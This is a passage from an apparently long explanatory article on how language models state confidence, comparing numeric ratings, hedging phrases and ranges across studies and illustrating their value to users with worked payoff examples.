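The models worked through each multiple-choice question four times without seeing the options. Software then divided the reasoning into overlapping stretches of 30 words and converted each stretch into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It measured how close the second-to-last stretch was to each option. The closest option counted as the answer, and the distances gave a probability that it was right. The researchers call this probability the geometric score. Separately, each model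 reread its reasoning and rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

The table shows the AUROC of stated confidence alone, and how much it added to the AUROC of the geometric score.

| Model and test | Stated confidence alone | Added to the geometric score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, MMLU-Pro | 0.738 | 0.112 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPQA Diamond | 0.628 | 0.055 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, MedQA | 0.787 | 0.017 |
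| Gemini 3.1 Pro, MMLU-Pro | 0.633 | 0.016 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPQA Diamond | 0.580 | 0.006 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, MedQA | 0.751 | 0.002 |

On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Gemini's stated confidence had a good AUROC by itself but added almost nothing to the geometric score, presumably because that score had already picked out most of the same errors. Claude's confidence on MMLU-Pro was about as good by itself and added far more. A company therefore can't learn from a good AUROC whether its users can already tell which answers are likely to be wrong.

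In a second experiment, another model proposed the possible answers. Stated confidence made a statistically detectable contribution in only six of 18 combinations of test and models. Each combination had about 200 questions, so the researchers could have missed small contributions.

Stated confidence did have one advantage. When none of a model's attempts reached the right option, the geometric score and a score based on how often the attempts agreed both tended to be higher than for the model's other errors. Stated confidence mostly didn't have this problem. Users who ask the same question several times to check the answer will probably have it too. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, DeepSeek Flash repeated four of its nine wrong answers in all three further attempts.

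### Confidence as a sign of commitment

High stated confidence may be a better sign of what a model will do next than of whether its answer is right. In experiments reported in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), models answered a question and rated their confidence. Later, they saw their answer again and chose between showing it to an imaginary user and replying "I don't know". The first prompt didn't mention this choice.

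Kumaran tested four models without extended reasoning, including GPT-4o and Gemma 4 31B, on two sets of multiple-choice questions. He measured how well their 0–100 confidence ratings predicted whether an answer was right and whether the model would commit to it. The AUROC for correctness was only 0.51–0.68. It was typically 0.20 higher for commitment, excluding Gemma 4 on one of the sets, where it gave a rating of 100 more than 98% of the time.

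After a standard correction for overconfidence, the probabilities that the models assigned internally to their chosen options predicted correctness better than the ratings did, with AUROCs of 0.62–0.80, and predicted commitment about equally well.

This pattern could arise even if stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of whether the answer is right, and the model committed whenever that estimate was above some cut-off. Confidence would then predict commitment better than correctness because commitment depends directly on it. To test this, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that the internal probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted commitment but was close to chance at predicting correctness. So the ratings seem to contain something that affects the model's behaviour but has little to do with whether the answer is correct. Stated confidence also predicted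 commitment better than correctness in four reasoning models.

This means a user gains only weak additional evidence when a model stands by its answer. Suppose the engraver reads "1874 (90% confident)" and asks the model whether it would stand by that date. A yes probably adds little to the 90%, and treating it as a second opinion would again count the same evidence twice. If he knows how often the model's "90%" is right, he can still rely on that figure, because a track record doesn't depend on how the model produces the number.

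### What better separation buys

AUROC has no unit that users care about, but Yona and colleagues translated it into correct answers lost. In the simulation described earlier, a calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 had to withhold 52% of its correct answers to reduce its error rate from 25% to 5%. The loss would be about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85, and it would be below 5% only at 0.95 or higher.

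The 5% seems to be a share of all questions, including those the model no longer answers. If confidence in right and wrong answers follows two bell curves of equal width, this reading gives almost exactly the simulation's 52%. Reducing errors to 5% of the *remaining* answers would mean withholding more than 90% of the right answers.

On that reading, 100 questions give the results below for the engraver and the quiz player. The engraver earns £100 for a right date and loses £400 for a wrong one. The quiz player gains a point for a right answer and loses a quarter of a point for a wrong one.

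| | Right answers shown | Wrong answers shown | Engraver | Quiz player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All answers | 75 | 25 | −£2,500 | 68.75 points |
| Doubtful answers withheld, AUROC 0.71 | 36 | 5 | £1,600 | 34.75 points |
| Doubtful answers withheld, AUROC 0.85 | 54 | 5 | £3,400 | 52.75 points |

The engraver would earn nothing if he checked every date, so even the weaker confidence is valuable to him. The improvement from 0.71 to 0.85 more than doubles its value. At both levels, the quiz player would do better seeing every answer. If the model showed every answer with its confidence, she could use them all, and the engraver could apply his own 80% threshold. Because the model is calibrated, that threshold would earn him at least as much as the 5% target.

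Yona and colleagues found that published AUROCs for realistic factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85, a range that includes Claude Opus 4.6's 0.806 on MMLU. They also wrote that 0.95 was far above anything reported for questions that demand a lot of knowledge. DeepSeek Flash's AUROC of 0.956 slightly exceeds 0.95, but it comes from trivia questions, 91% of which the model answered correctly.

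### A score that averages over thresholds

The 5% target represents a single policy. In *BAS*, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose the Behavioral Alignment Score, which covers every threshold. It assumes that each user acts when the stated confidence is at least a threshold t. The payoffs, which Kalai and colleagues suggested for tests, are 1 for acting on a right answer, −t/(1 − t) for acting on a wrong one and 0 for not acting. The score averages these payoffs over thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1.

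*Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) gives the result as a formula. An answer with stated confidence c contributes

- c if it is right
- c + ln(1 − c) if it is wrong.

A right answer given with confidence c contributes c, because users with thresholds up to c act and gain 1 each, and they make up a share c of all users. If the answer is wrong, the same users act, and adding up their losses gives the logarithm. A wrong answer at 50% confidence contributes −0.19, one at 95% contributes −2.05 and one at 99% contributes −3.62.

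The table compares the score with AUROC and log loss for the three imaginary models from the first section, which give the same answers and are right 60% of the time. Log loss is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, so lower is better.

| Model | AUROC | Log loss | Behavioral Alignment Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (60% on every answer) | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.23 |
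| Sorted (90% and 30%) | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| Overconfident (95% and 85%) | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.09 |

The sorted and overconfident models have the same AUROC, but the overconfident model scores worse than even the constant one on the other two measures. A bare claim with a known track record is equivalent to the constant model, so the table also shows that readers who take the overconfident numbers at face value would do worse on average than if they hadn't seen them.

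Log loss and the Behavioral Alignment Score both give a model its best expected score when it states the true probability. Log loss penalises 5% confidence in a right answer exactly as much as 95% confidence in a wrong one, whereas the Behavioral Alignment Score treats the first as a missed gain of 0.95 and the second as a loss of 2.05.

This can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose both are right 60% of the time, but one always states 95% confidence and the other always states 10%. The model that states 95% has the better log loss (1.23 against 1.42), but the model that states 10% has the better Behavioral Alignment Score (0.06 against −0.25). A reader who takes stated confidence at face value would gain little and lose little by using the model that states 10%.

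The penalty for overconfidence is heavy because the gain is fixed at 1 while the loss grows with the threshold. A user with a threshold of 99% loses 99 when she acts on a wrong answer, and one with a threshold of 99.9% loses 999. The common scale used in earlier sections keeps every user's stakes the same size, because a user gains 1 − t from acting on a right answer and loses t from acting on a wrong one. Averaging the same decisions on that scale gives c − c²/2 for a right answer and −c²/2 for a wrong one, which equals half of the accuracy minus half of the Brier score. So the choice between the two scores depends on how much weight a company gives to its users with the most to lose.

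*Confidence Reasoning Graphs* points out that one wrong answer given with near certainty can dominate the Behavioral Alignment Score. The penalty for a wrong answer is infinite at exactly 100% confidence, so researchers have to cap stated confidence to get a usable average. The score also assumes an even spread of thresholds. Wu and colleagues allow other weightings, but a company would need to know its users' stakes to choose one, and any average can hide losses for some users.

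Across a range of models and tasks, larger and more accurate models tended to do better on the score, although even frontier models were sometimes severely overconfident. Models with similar calibration errors could have very different scores because some made a few errors with very high confidence. Recalibration improved the results, and so did asking a model for several possible answers with a probability for each.

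### The model's own policy and the user's

A user could also leave the decision to the model by telling it how harmful a mistake would be. Wang and colleagues used an evaluation called RiskEval to test how well this works. Ten models, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, took exams on which a right answer earned one point, abstaining earned nothing and a wrong answer lost λ points. The prompt gave the value of λ, which ranged from 0.1 to 100, and asked for a confidence level with each answer. Answering is worthwhile only when confidence is above λ/(1 + λ), which ranged from 9% to 99%. The prompt did not mention this threshold.

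The models answered almost every question whatever the penalty. Telling them to abstain when their confidence was too low made almost no difference. Their stated confidence also hardly changed with the penalty. This is good for users, because a confidence number that depended on the penalty would no longer be an estimate of whether the answer is right.

Wang and colleagues then replaced the models' own decisions with a rule that applies the threshold λ/(1 + λ) to their stated confidence, and calculated the score it would have produced. The table gives their results for five models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 or more, which correspond to thresholds of at least 91%. They divided the points by 1 + λ to put them on the common scale.

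| Model | Average stated confidence | Model decides | Threshold applied to stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | −0.775 | −0.462 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 76% | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| GPT-5 mini | 67% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5 nano | 51% | −0.688 | −0.004 |

The threshold rule did better than the model's own decisions for all ten models, so a user who would otherwise have acted on every answer would lose much less by following the rule. But all ten results are still below zero, the score for never acting. A user who knew that the models got most of these questions wrong would ignore every answer at these stakes, and taking the stated confidence at face value would make her worse off.

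GPT-5 nano comes closest to zero because the rule rarely let its answers through, given the lower confidence it stated. A model that always stated 10% would have scored exactly zero. GPT-5 nano's confidence was not especially good at identifying right answers, and Gemini 3 Flash's confidence ranked its answers much more usefully.

On GPQA Diamond, where the models were more often right, the rule again beat the models' own decisions in every case. Averaged over all penalties, the improvement ranged from 0.020 for Gemini 3 Flash to 0.157 for Gemma 3n, and nine of the ten models scored above zero with the rule. A user who knew only a model's overall accuracy could get some of that improvement without any stated confidence, by acting on all its answers when the penalty was low and on none when it was high. The researchers would have to compare the threshold rule with that policy to find out how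 much stated confidence adds.

Under other conditions, models can use their confidence to decide when to abstain. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, GPT-4o and three other models were more likely to abstain from multiple-choice questions on which their confidence had been low. Gemma 3 27B abstained less when the researchers strengthened its activations associated with high confidence, and more when they weakened them. The models also adjusted their abstention to a stated threshold when the instructions told them to choose an answer, rate their confidence and abstain if the rating was below the threshold.

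RiskEval gave the models a penalty and left them to work out the threshold, which may explain the difference, although the models and most of the questions also differed. A user who wants a model to abstain should therefore give it a threshold, such as 80%, rather than describe the penalty for a mistake. If the model states its confidence with every answer, she can apply the threshold herself instead of relying on the model to decide when to abstain.

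## Tests of wording: what is lost when confidence is put into phrases

When a model writes "The school probably opened in 1874", it turns its uncertainty into the word "probably", and the user then turns that word back into a probability or makes a decision that implies one. The first step loses information if the model uses the same phrase for answers it is more and less sure of. At the second step, the user can misread the phrase. If such answers are right 70% of the time, a user who reads "probably" as 90% will trust them too much, just as if the model had said 90% and the user had believed it.

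### One phrase for two levels of confidence

Suppose a model again gets 70 of 100 local history questions right, but now has three levels of confidence. It is 90% sure of 40 answers, 70% sure of another 40 and 30% sure of the last 20, and it is calibrated at each level. The company replaces both "90%" and "70%" with "probably", and "30%" with "possibly". Together, the "probably" answers are right 80% of the time. The table gives the average payoff per answer, on the common scale, for users who know all the track records.

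| Threshold t | Bare claims | Phrases | Percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |

Users with thresholds below 70% or above 90% lose nothing when phrases replace percentages, because they would treat the two upper levels alike anyway. Users in between lose some or all of what they gained from the percentages. The engraver, whose threshold is 80%, loses the most. With percentages, he casts the 40 dates marked 90% and earns an average of £20 per answer across all 100. With phrases, he can't pick those dates out, and if he cast every "probably", his £6,400 gain on the right dates would be cancelled by an equal loss on the wrong ones.

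Phrases converted from percentages contain no information that the percentages lack, so they can't be more useful to anyone who knows how often each percentage and phrase has been right. But when a model writes "probably" without first writing a number, its phrases might separate right answers from wrong ones better than its percentages do. Percentages also bunch together, as they did for the model that used only eight values. How much information is lost by using phrases therefore depends on how models use them.

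### Do models use different phrases for different levels?

Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models on 11 sets of questions. They examined whether each model used phrases such as "perhaps" consistently, even if it didn't use them as people do. They told the models to hedge when uncertain, with at most one hedge per sentence. To measure a model's internal confidence in a sentence, the researchers sampled more answers to the same question and had another model judge how many contradicted the sentence. If two in ten did, the confidence was 80%. They then averaged the confidence over all the sentences in which the model had used a given phrase, and treated sentences without a hedge as a separate group.

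Within one set of questions, each phrase expressed a fairly stable level of confidence. The average confidence for a phrase differed from the model's confidence in new sentences by 8 to 16 percentage points, depending on the model. The error grew to 12–29 points when the new sentences came from a different set of questions.

The phrases also had similar average confidence levels. Liu and Cohan divided the standard deviation of these averages by their mean, which gave 0.16 for GPT-5 and 0.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If a model's phrases averaged 80% confidence, those figures would mean standard deviations of about 13 and 6 percentage points. The averages were this close even though the models' confidence in individual sentences generally ranged from 0 to 100%.

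They calculated the same ratio for a single phrase across the different sets of questions. In 12 of the 13 models, it was larger than the spread between phrases within a set. The confidence behind a phrase such as "probably" therefore depended on the subject at least as much as on the phrase itself. This is partly because some sets were harder than others. In several models, the confidence behind a phrase was higher on sets that the model answered more accurately. A user who learned what a model's phrases meant on easy questions would trust them too much on hard ones.

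Most models ranked their phrases in a similar order from one set to the next, but much of that agreement came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. With unhedged sentences left out, the average rank correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For those two models, a user could put some trust in whether the model hedged, but much less in which hedge it used. Telling models they had good access to their own uncertainty didn't help, and the phrases moved closer together in all four models that Liu and Cohan tried this on.

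These tests compare phrases with the model's consistency, but the engraver needs to know whether the date is right. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) tested how well an answer's wording indicates whether it is correct in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* They trained a small program on people's ratings of hedged sentences, used it to score each answer's wording, and checked how well the scores separated right answers from wrong ones. The table shows the AUROC for five of the ten models they tested on SimpleQA, a set of short but difficult factual questions.

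| Model | Phrases, no request to hedge | Phrases, asked to hedge | Percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.616 | 0.818 | 0.492 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.759 | 0.808 | 0.808 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.510 | 0.697 | 0.527 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 0.474 | 0.562 | 0.734 |
| GPT-5 | 0.504 | 0.528 | 0.723 |

When they weren't asked to hedge, seven of the ten models scored between 0.47 and 0.55, so their ordinary wording gave almost no indication of which answers were right. Asking for hedges raised every model's score. Phrases then worked at least as well as percentages for five models and worse for the other five. Claude Sonnet 4's percentages were no better than chance, but its hedges were among the best signals in the study. A company therefore needs to test both forms on its own model, because percentages aren't always more informative than phrases.

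The figures count a refusal to answer as zero confidence, so they partly reflect how well the models declined questions. Tao and colleagues measured calibration without refusals, and it was still poor. Even with the request, the expected calibration error of the phrases was 0.20 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.47 for GPT-5. A user who gave the phrases their usual meaning would have badly misjudged how often GPT-5 was right.

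### What readers take a phrase to mean

People broadly agree on how to rank probability phrases but disagree about how probable each one means. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, showed 94 people sentences such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets" and asked how probable Maria thought it was, in steps of five points. They tested 14 phrases, using statements that nobody could check so that readers' own knowledge wouldn't interfere.

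The group's most common answer rose steadily from the least to the most confident phrases, but individuals varied a good deal. A person's answer matched a randomly chosen participant's only 17.6% of the time, and for a typical phrase, a person's average was about 9 points from the group's.

Reading a phrase as nine points higher or lower than the average reader does can be enough to change a decision. Suppose answers marked "probably" are right 80% of the time and readers on average take the word to mean 80%. One user reads it as 89% and has a threshold of 85%, so she acts when she shouldn't and loses 0.05 per answer on the common scale. Another reads it as 71% and has a threshold of 75%, so he holds back and misses a gain of the same size. Both errors occur even though the model uses the word accurately, and no other word would suit both users. Printing "80%" beside the phrase would remove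 this problem for anyone who takes the number at face value.

Ratings collected by Tao and colleagues suggest that people's interpretations vary more for the sentences models actually write. The researchers had language models generate hedged answers at five intended levels of confidence, from certain to completely unsure, and paid people to rate 10,000 of them, with five ratings for each. They kept only ratings within one standard deviation of the average that careful raters gave for the intended level. Of 50,000 ratings, 12,762 remained, and only 1,622 sentences still had the three ratings needed for the final test. Careless rating explains some of the losses, but the researchers also note that 30% and 70% are both reasonable readings of "I believe the answer is apple". On the remaining sentences, which were the ones people agreed about, their scoring program was typically within about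 7 points of the average rating.

Language models interpret the phrases much as the average person does. In the experiment by Belem and colleagues, seven of ten models matched the group's answers better than individual participants did. GPT-4's average for a phrase was within 5 points of the group's, compared with 9 for a typical person. A model that interprets "very likely" as people do may still not use it that way in its own answers.

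Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for this mismatch in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*. They compiled the average human reading of 115 phrases from earlier psychology studies, including 92% for "almost certain", 85% for "very likely", 66% for "likely" and 63% for "I think". They then fitted a second set of values to GPT-4o's answers to science exam questions, choosing for each phrase the value that best predicted whether the answer was right. The fitted values were 67.7% for "almost certain", 35.5% for "very likely", 0% for "likely" and 71.0% for "I think".

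The values that Duan and colleagues present as GPT-4o's probabilities, for comparison with the human ones, may actually be ranks. Every value is a multiple of 1/31, from exactly 0 for the lowest phrase to exactly 1 for the highest, as would be expected if 32 phrases had been ranked and spaced evenly. The order is still informative, though some phrases may have occurred too rarely to be placed reliably. On these questions, "I think" was a better sign of a correct answer than "very likely", the reverse of what a reader would assume.

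A more direct test used arithmetic word problems. When the researchers scored GPT-4o's confidence phrases by the values people give them, the AUROC was 0.41, so wrong answers tended to have the more confident wording. It rose to about 0.6 with values fitted to the model's record on other questions. The phrases would therefore mislead a reader who took them in their usual sense, but would be mildly useful to one who knew how often each had been right. The human values worked better elsewhere and beat chance in seven of the eight combinations of model and test. On the science questions, values fitted to one model also worked fairly well for others, with AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.72.

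A phrase may also pass through a second model before anyone reads it, for instance when an assistant summarises a report. Belem and colleagues found that the second model can misjudge the confidence the phrase expresses. They repeated their experiment with statements that are plainly true or false, again asking only what the speaker believed. The six best models rated the speaker's confidence 7 points lower on average when the statement was false, a much larger difference than people showed. In an informal trial, ChatGPT wrote headlines for two invented reports that both called their finding "probable". It wrote that scientists "conclude" that human activity drives climate change, but that a study "suggests" a "possible" link between vaccines and autism. The caution about vaccines may be wise, but a reader can't tell from either headline how sure the original scientists were.

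### Hedges that report how stable an answer is

A model can't always determine whether its answer is right, but it might be able to predict whether it would give the same answer again. Yona and colleagues propose that the doubt expressed in a hedge should match how unstable the answer is, and they call this aim faithful uncertainty. "I'm confident" would mean that the model would probably repeat the answer if asked again, and "I'm not sure" would mean that it might well give a conflicting one.

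Their main argument is that faithful hedging is achievable because a model only has to match its words to its own state, and everything it needs for that is inside the model. Removing every error would require matching its answers to the world. They add that, if the model's confidence is calibrated, hedging lets it give right answers that a cautious model would withhold while still warning the user about wrong ones.

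That second argument depends on calibration, which faithfulness doesn't guarantee. Suppose a model gives 100 answers and hedges exactly the 40 it would change if asked again. If 54 of the 60 stable answers are right and 16 of the 40 unstable ones are, the hedges are as good as the "high" and "low" labels from earlier, and an engraver who casts only the unhedged dates earns £30 per answer. Now suppose the questions are about a district where the model has learned many wrong dates from a popular website. It might then be right on 70% of each group, or 42 of the stable answers and 28 of the unstable ones. The hedges are still faithful, but they no longer help separate right answers from wrong ones, and an engraver who casts only the unhedged dates loses £30 per answer.

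Real models fall between these two cases. Yona and colleagues cite a study by Farquhar and colleagues in which a measure of how much repeated answers differ in meaning had an average AUROC of 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task. Tao and colleagues used a similar measure on SimpleQA and got between 0.67 and 0.82 for eight models. Stability is therefore a reasonable guide to correctness, roughly as good as the better percentages and hedges in the same study. But some errors are stable, and a faithful model's wording will be confident in those cases. DeepSeek Flash, for example, repeated four out of nine errors every time.

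Yona and colleagues accept this. They call such errors "honest mistakes" and argue that only more knowledge can remove them, so developers should work on both knowledge and faithful hedging. This is a fair answer to the charge that the model misled anyone about its own confidence, but the engraver still has to pay for a new plaque. He needs to know how often the model's unhedged answers to his kind of question are wrong, and faithful hedging alone doesn't provide that information.

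A hedge can also be useful without being faithful to the model's internal state. Yona and colleagues warn that a model might learn to hedge by rule of thumb, for example whenever a question contains a rare name, regardless of that state. Such a hedge would misreport the model's uncertainty, but it would still help users if models do make more mistakes about rare names.

It is also somewhat unclear what should count as a model's internal confidence. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) studied models that write out long chains of reasoning before answering. They measured confidence at each step of the reasoning in three ways: from the model's internal activations together with the probabilities of the words it wrote, from how sharply it favoured its most likely next words, and from how often it produced a consistent step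 when restarted from the same point. On Humanity's Last Exam, the three measures averaged 82%, 61% and 70% for QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model. Across models and tasks, the decisiveness of the wording correlated at 0.63 with the second measure but only 0.10 with the third, which is the closest to stability in Yona and colleagues' sense. How faithful the same text appears can therefore depend heavily on the measure used.

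The wording of the reasoning was also a poor guide to whether the answers were right. DeepSeek-R1-8B wrote slightly more decisively on Humanity's Last Exam, where it got 6% of the answers right, than on a set of legal questions, where it got 76% right. Training on long reasoning examples made two other models sound much more hesitant, while their internal confidence mostly stayed as high as before. Readers would therefore be wrong to take each "wait, maybe" in a model's visible reasoning as a sign of doubt, because it is a habit of style.

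### Judging a text by the forecasts people make from it

Linguistic calibration concerns only what the reader ends up believing, so it doesn't require knowing the model's inner confidence. Mielke and colleagues used the term for single answers. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) extended it to whole paragraphs, which may contain many claims with different degrees of doubt.

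In their account, a user asks a model to write about a topic and later faces a specific question that the text bears on. Let z be the text, x the question and f(x, z) the probabilities the reader gives to the possible answers after reading z. The model is linguistically calibrated for that reader if the reader's forecasts are calibrated. In one version of the definition,

Pr(y is the right answer | f(x, z) gives y probability β) = β

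for every answer y and every β. If someone reads many of the model's paragraphs about schools and gives 70% to a date after each, 70% of those dates should be right. The definition covers both steps at once. A model could use "probably" in an odd way and still pass, provided its readers had come to understand it in the same odd way.

Band and colleagues reward the model with a strictly proper score, the logarithm of the probability that the reader gives to the right answer. Calibration alone would be too weak a target, since a vague text can leave readers with forecasts that are calibrated but useless. The logarithmic score penalises leaving out information as well as false confidence. Suppose the school opened in 1874. If a paragraph states 1847 without hedging and leaves the reader giving 1874 a 5% chance, the reward is ln 0.05, or about −3.0. If it gives 1847 as likely but mentions 1874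 as an alternative, the reader might give 1874 a 30% chance, for a reward of −1.2. If it leaves out the date, the reader has to guess among many years and might give 1874 only a 1% chance, for a reward of −4.6.

The researchers trained Llama 2 7B, a small open model, in two stages. In the first, the model as it was before this training wrote many paragraphs in response to the same request, and a larger model merged them into one, wording each claim according to how many of the paragraphs contained it. A claim found in nine out of ten might get "I am fairly sure" or "90%". Training on these summaries taught the model to express how consistently it makes each claim. In the second stage, the researchers took questions with known answers, turned each into a request for a paragraph, and used reinforcement learning to reward paragraphs that led to good forecasts. The first stage resembles faithful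 uncertainty. The second goes further because the model loses reward for claims that it always repeats but that are usually wrong.

Band and colleagues report that readers, both humans and language models, made much better calibrated forecasts from the trained model's texts than from those of versions of the same model trained for factual accuracy. Accuracy was about the same. The improvement carried over to tasks the model wasn't trained on, namely scientific and biomedical questions and writing biographies. The main limit is that the paper defines calibration for a particular reader. If two people take "fairly sure" to mean probabilities 20 percentage points apart, the same text can't be calibrated for both.

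Later methods need fewer resources, and most train the model without human readers. Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to choose among five levels of hedging based on how much its repeated answers differed. On one set of questions, this raised the AUROC of its wording from 0.50 to 0.73 and cut the calibration error from 0.44 to 0.28. On SimpleQA, the AUROC rose only from 0.48 to 0.58, and the calibration error stayed above 0.75.

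Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, rewrite a model's answers without changing the model. They represent each hedge as a distribution of the probabilities that readers might take from it. The mean gives the typical reading, and the concentration shows how closely readers agree. Their system estimates this distribution for an answer, corrects the mean using past answers that people have marked right or wrong, and finds the hedges whose distributions are closest to the corrected one. A language model then works those hedges into the text. They report that this method reduces calibration error by up to 58%.

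Belem and colleagues' findings fit better with treating a phrase as a distribution than as a single value. But Yeh and colleagues used language models to interpret the hedges in their collection, and Belem and colleagues found that models' interpretations vary less than people's. The collection therefore probably understates how differently two customers would interpret the same sentence.

### Ranges where one number is not justified

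Phrases may have one advantage over a percentage, because they don't imply more precision than the model has. A range such as "60–95%" could offer the same advantage without leaving the reader to guess what a word means. A range is most appropriate when there is little evidence for a single figure. If a company has checked only ten of a model's answers about village schools and seven were right, the model's true accuracy on that topic could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. With 700 right out of a thousand, it is between about 67% and 73%.

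If the engraver must choose at once and can't learn anything more first, the range adds little. He needs the average probability, which is about 70% in both cases, so he should call the archivist either way.

The range is useful if he can learn more before deciding. Suppose the model's date is equally likely to come from the school's own register or from a local website. A date from the register is 95% likely to be right, and one from the website is 60% likely. The average is 77.5%, so if he knew only that, he would check every date and save nothing. If he could find out the source, he would cast the dates from the register without checking, saving £75 on each, and check the others. Knowing the source is therefore worth up to £37.50 per date to him. It would be worth nothing if dates from both sources were 77.5% likely to be right. He can't tell which situation he is in from "77.5%" alone,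 but he can from "60–95%, depending on the source".

The reason for a model's doubt matters as much as the width of the range. Yona and colleagues argue that a single confidence score is not enough because a model can be uncertain for different reasons, and that "It depends on what you meant" should not sound like "I don't recall". The user needs to clarify the question in the first case and consult another source in the second.

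Ranges are also difficult to check, because a single answer is either right or wrong and can't confirm or refute "60–95%". A company could collect all the answers given that range and check whether the share that were right falls inside it. But a model that always stated "0–100%" would always pass, so the measure would also have to reward narrow ranges.

Gani and colleagues' three measures assess the steps of a model's reasoning, not its final answer, so none of them estimates how often the model's answers are right, and neither does their average or the range between them. On Humanity's Last Exam, that range would have been 61–82% for a model that got 11% of the answers right.

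Readers would also have to decide which part of the range to use. Suppose answers marked "75–95%" are right 85% of the time. An engraver who uses the middle of the range casts those plaques without checking the dates and gains £25 on each, on average, while a cautious engraver who uses the lower end checks every date and gains nothing. If answers marked "60–90%" are right 75% of the time, an optimistic engraver who uses the upper end casts the plaques without checking and loses an average of £25 on each.

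## Experiments with hedged answers: what readers believe and accept

The people in Belem and colleagues' experiment only had to judge what a phrase meant. Someone who asks a model a question also has to decide whether to believe the answer. If the model hedges mostly when it is wrong, readers can use its hedges to tell good answers from bad ones. If it hedges at random, they learn nothing about any single answer but may become more cautious, which helps those who would otherwise trust the model too much. An experiment can show a benefit from hedging in either case, so it matters how the researchers chose which answers to hedge.

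### Hedges placed at random

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions that most people can't answer unaided. Participants could use any source, and most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers took these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, with minor edits, and chose the questions so that half of the answers were right.

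One of four groups saw the AI's answers without hedges, and another worked without the AI. In the other two groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or in an impersonal form ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so the hedges carried no information about whether an answer was right.

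| | AI, no hedges | "I'm not sure, but..." | "It's not clear, but..." | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer agrees with the AI's | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Confidence in the AI's answer (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Confidence in own final answer (1–5) | 4.30 | 4.34 | 4.27 | 4.22 |
| Final answer is right | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Wish to use the system (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

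Compared with people who saw no hedges, those who saw "I'm not sure" agreed with the AI less often, were less confident in its answers and got more questions right. All three differences were statistically significant. The impersonal hedge had smaller effects in the same direction, but none were significant.

*When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites this experiment as evidence that people are highly sensitive to how a model phrases its doubt, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. When Kim and colleagues directly compared first-person and impersonal hedges, the only significant difference was in how much people wanted to use the system. Within each group, agreement was lower for hedged answers than for unhedged ones, and the drop was larger for the impersonal form (from 84.7% to 70.9%) than for the first-person form (from 79.5% to 73.4%).

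The next table shows how often people's final answers were right when the AI was right and when it was wrong. The figures come from an exploratory analysis, so they are less certain than the main results.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI, no hedges | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| "I'm not sure" group, unhedged answers | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| "I'm not sure" group, hedged answers | 89.2% | 52.0% |
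| "It's not clear" group, unhedged answers | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| "It's not clear" group, hedged answers | 83.1% | 48.0% |

On questions the AI got wrong, people who saw its answer without a hedge were right only a third of the time, while people without the AI were right nearly two-thirds of the time. Hedges narrowed this gap, but they also made people somewhat less accurate when the AI was right.

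### How a hedge without information can help

Participants didn't know that the hedges were random. If they had known, they could have ignored the hedges and done no worse. Of the 186 people who saw hedges, 102 thought the AI hedged because it had trouble with the particular question, for instance because its sources conflicted. Some then looked elsewhere. In the "I'm not sure" group, people reported doing their own internet search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones.

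Looking elsewhere helped because the AI was right only half of the time, whereas people without it got 74% of the questions right. With a better AI, the same caution could lower accuracy. In the "I'm not sure" group, a hedge lowered accuracy by 3.0 points when the AI was right and raised it by 8.4 points when it was wrong. If people reacted the same way to a more accurate AI, random hedges would stop helping once it was right about 74% of the time. The impersonal hedge lowered accuracy by 11.7 points when the AI was right and raised it by 15.2 points when it was wrong, so it would stop helping at about 57%.

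Suppose a model is right 75% of the time, but readers take its plain answers to be 90% reliable. The company adds "I'm not sure, but" to every answer, and readers now take them to be 70% reliable. The effect depends on the reader's threshold:

- Readers with thresholds between 70% and 75% stop acting on answers that were worth acting on, and lose up to 0.05 per answer on the common scale.
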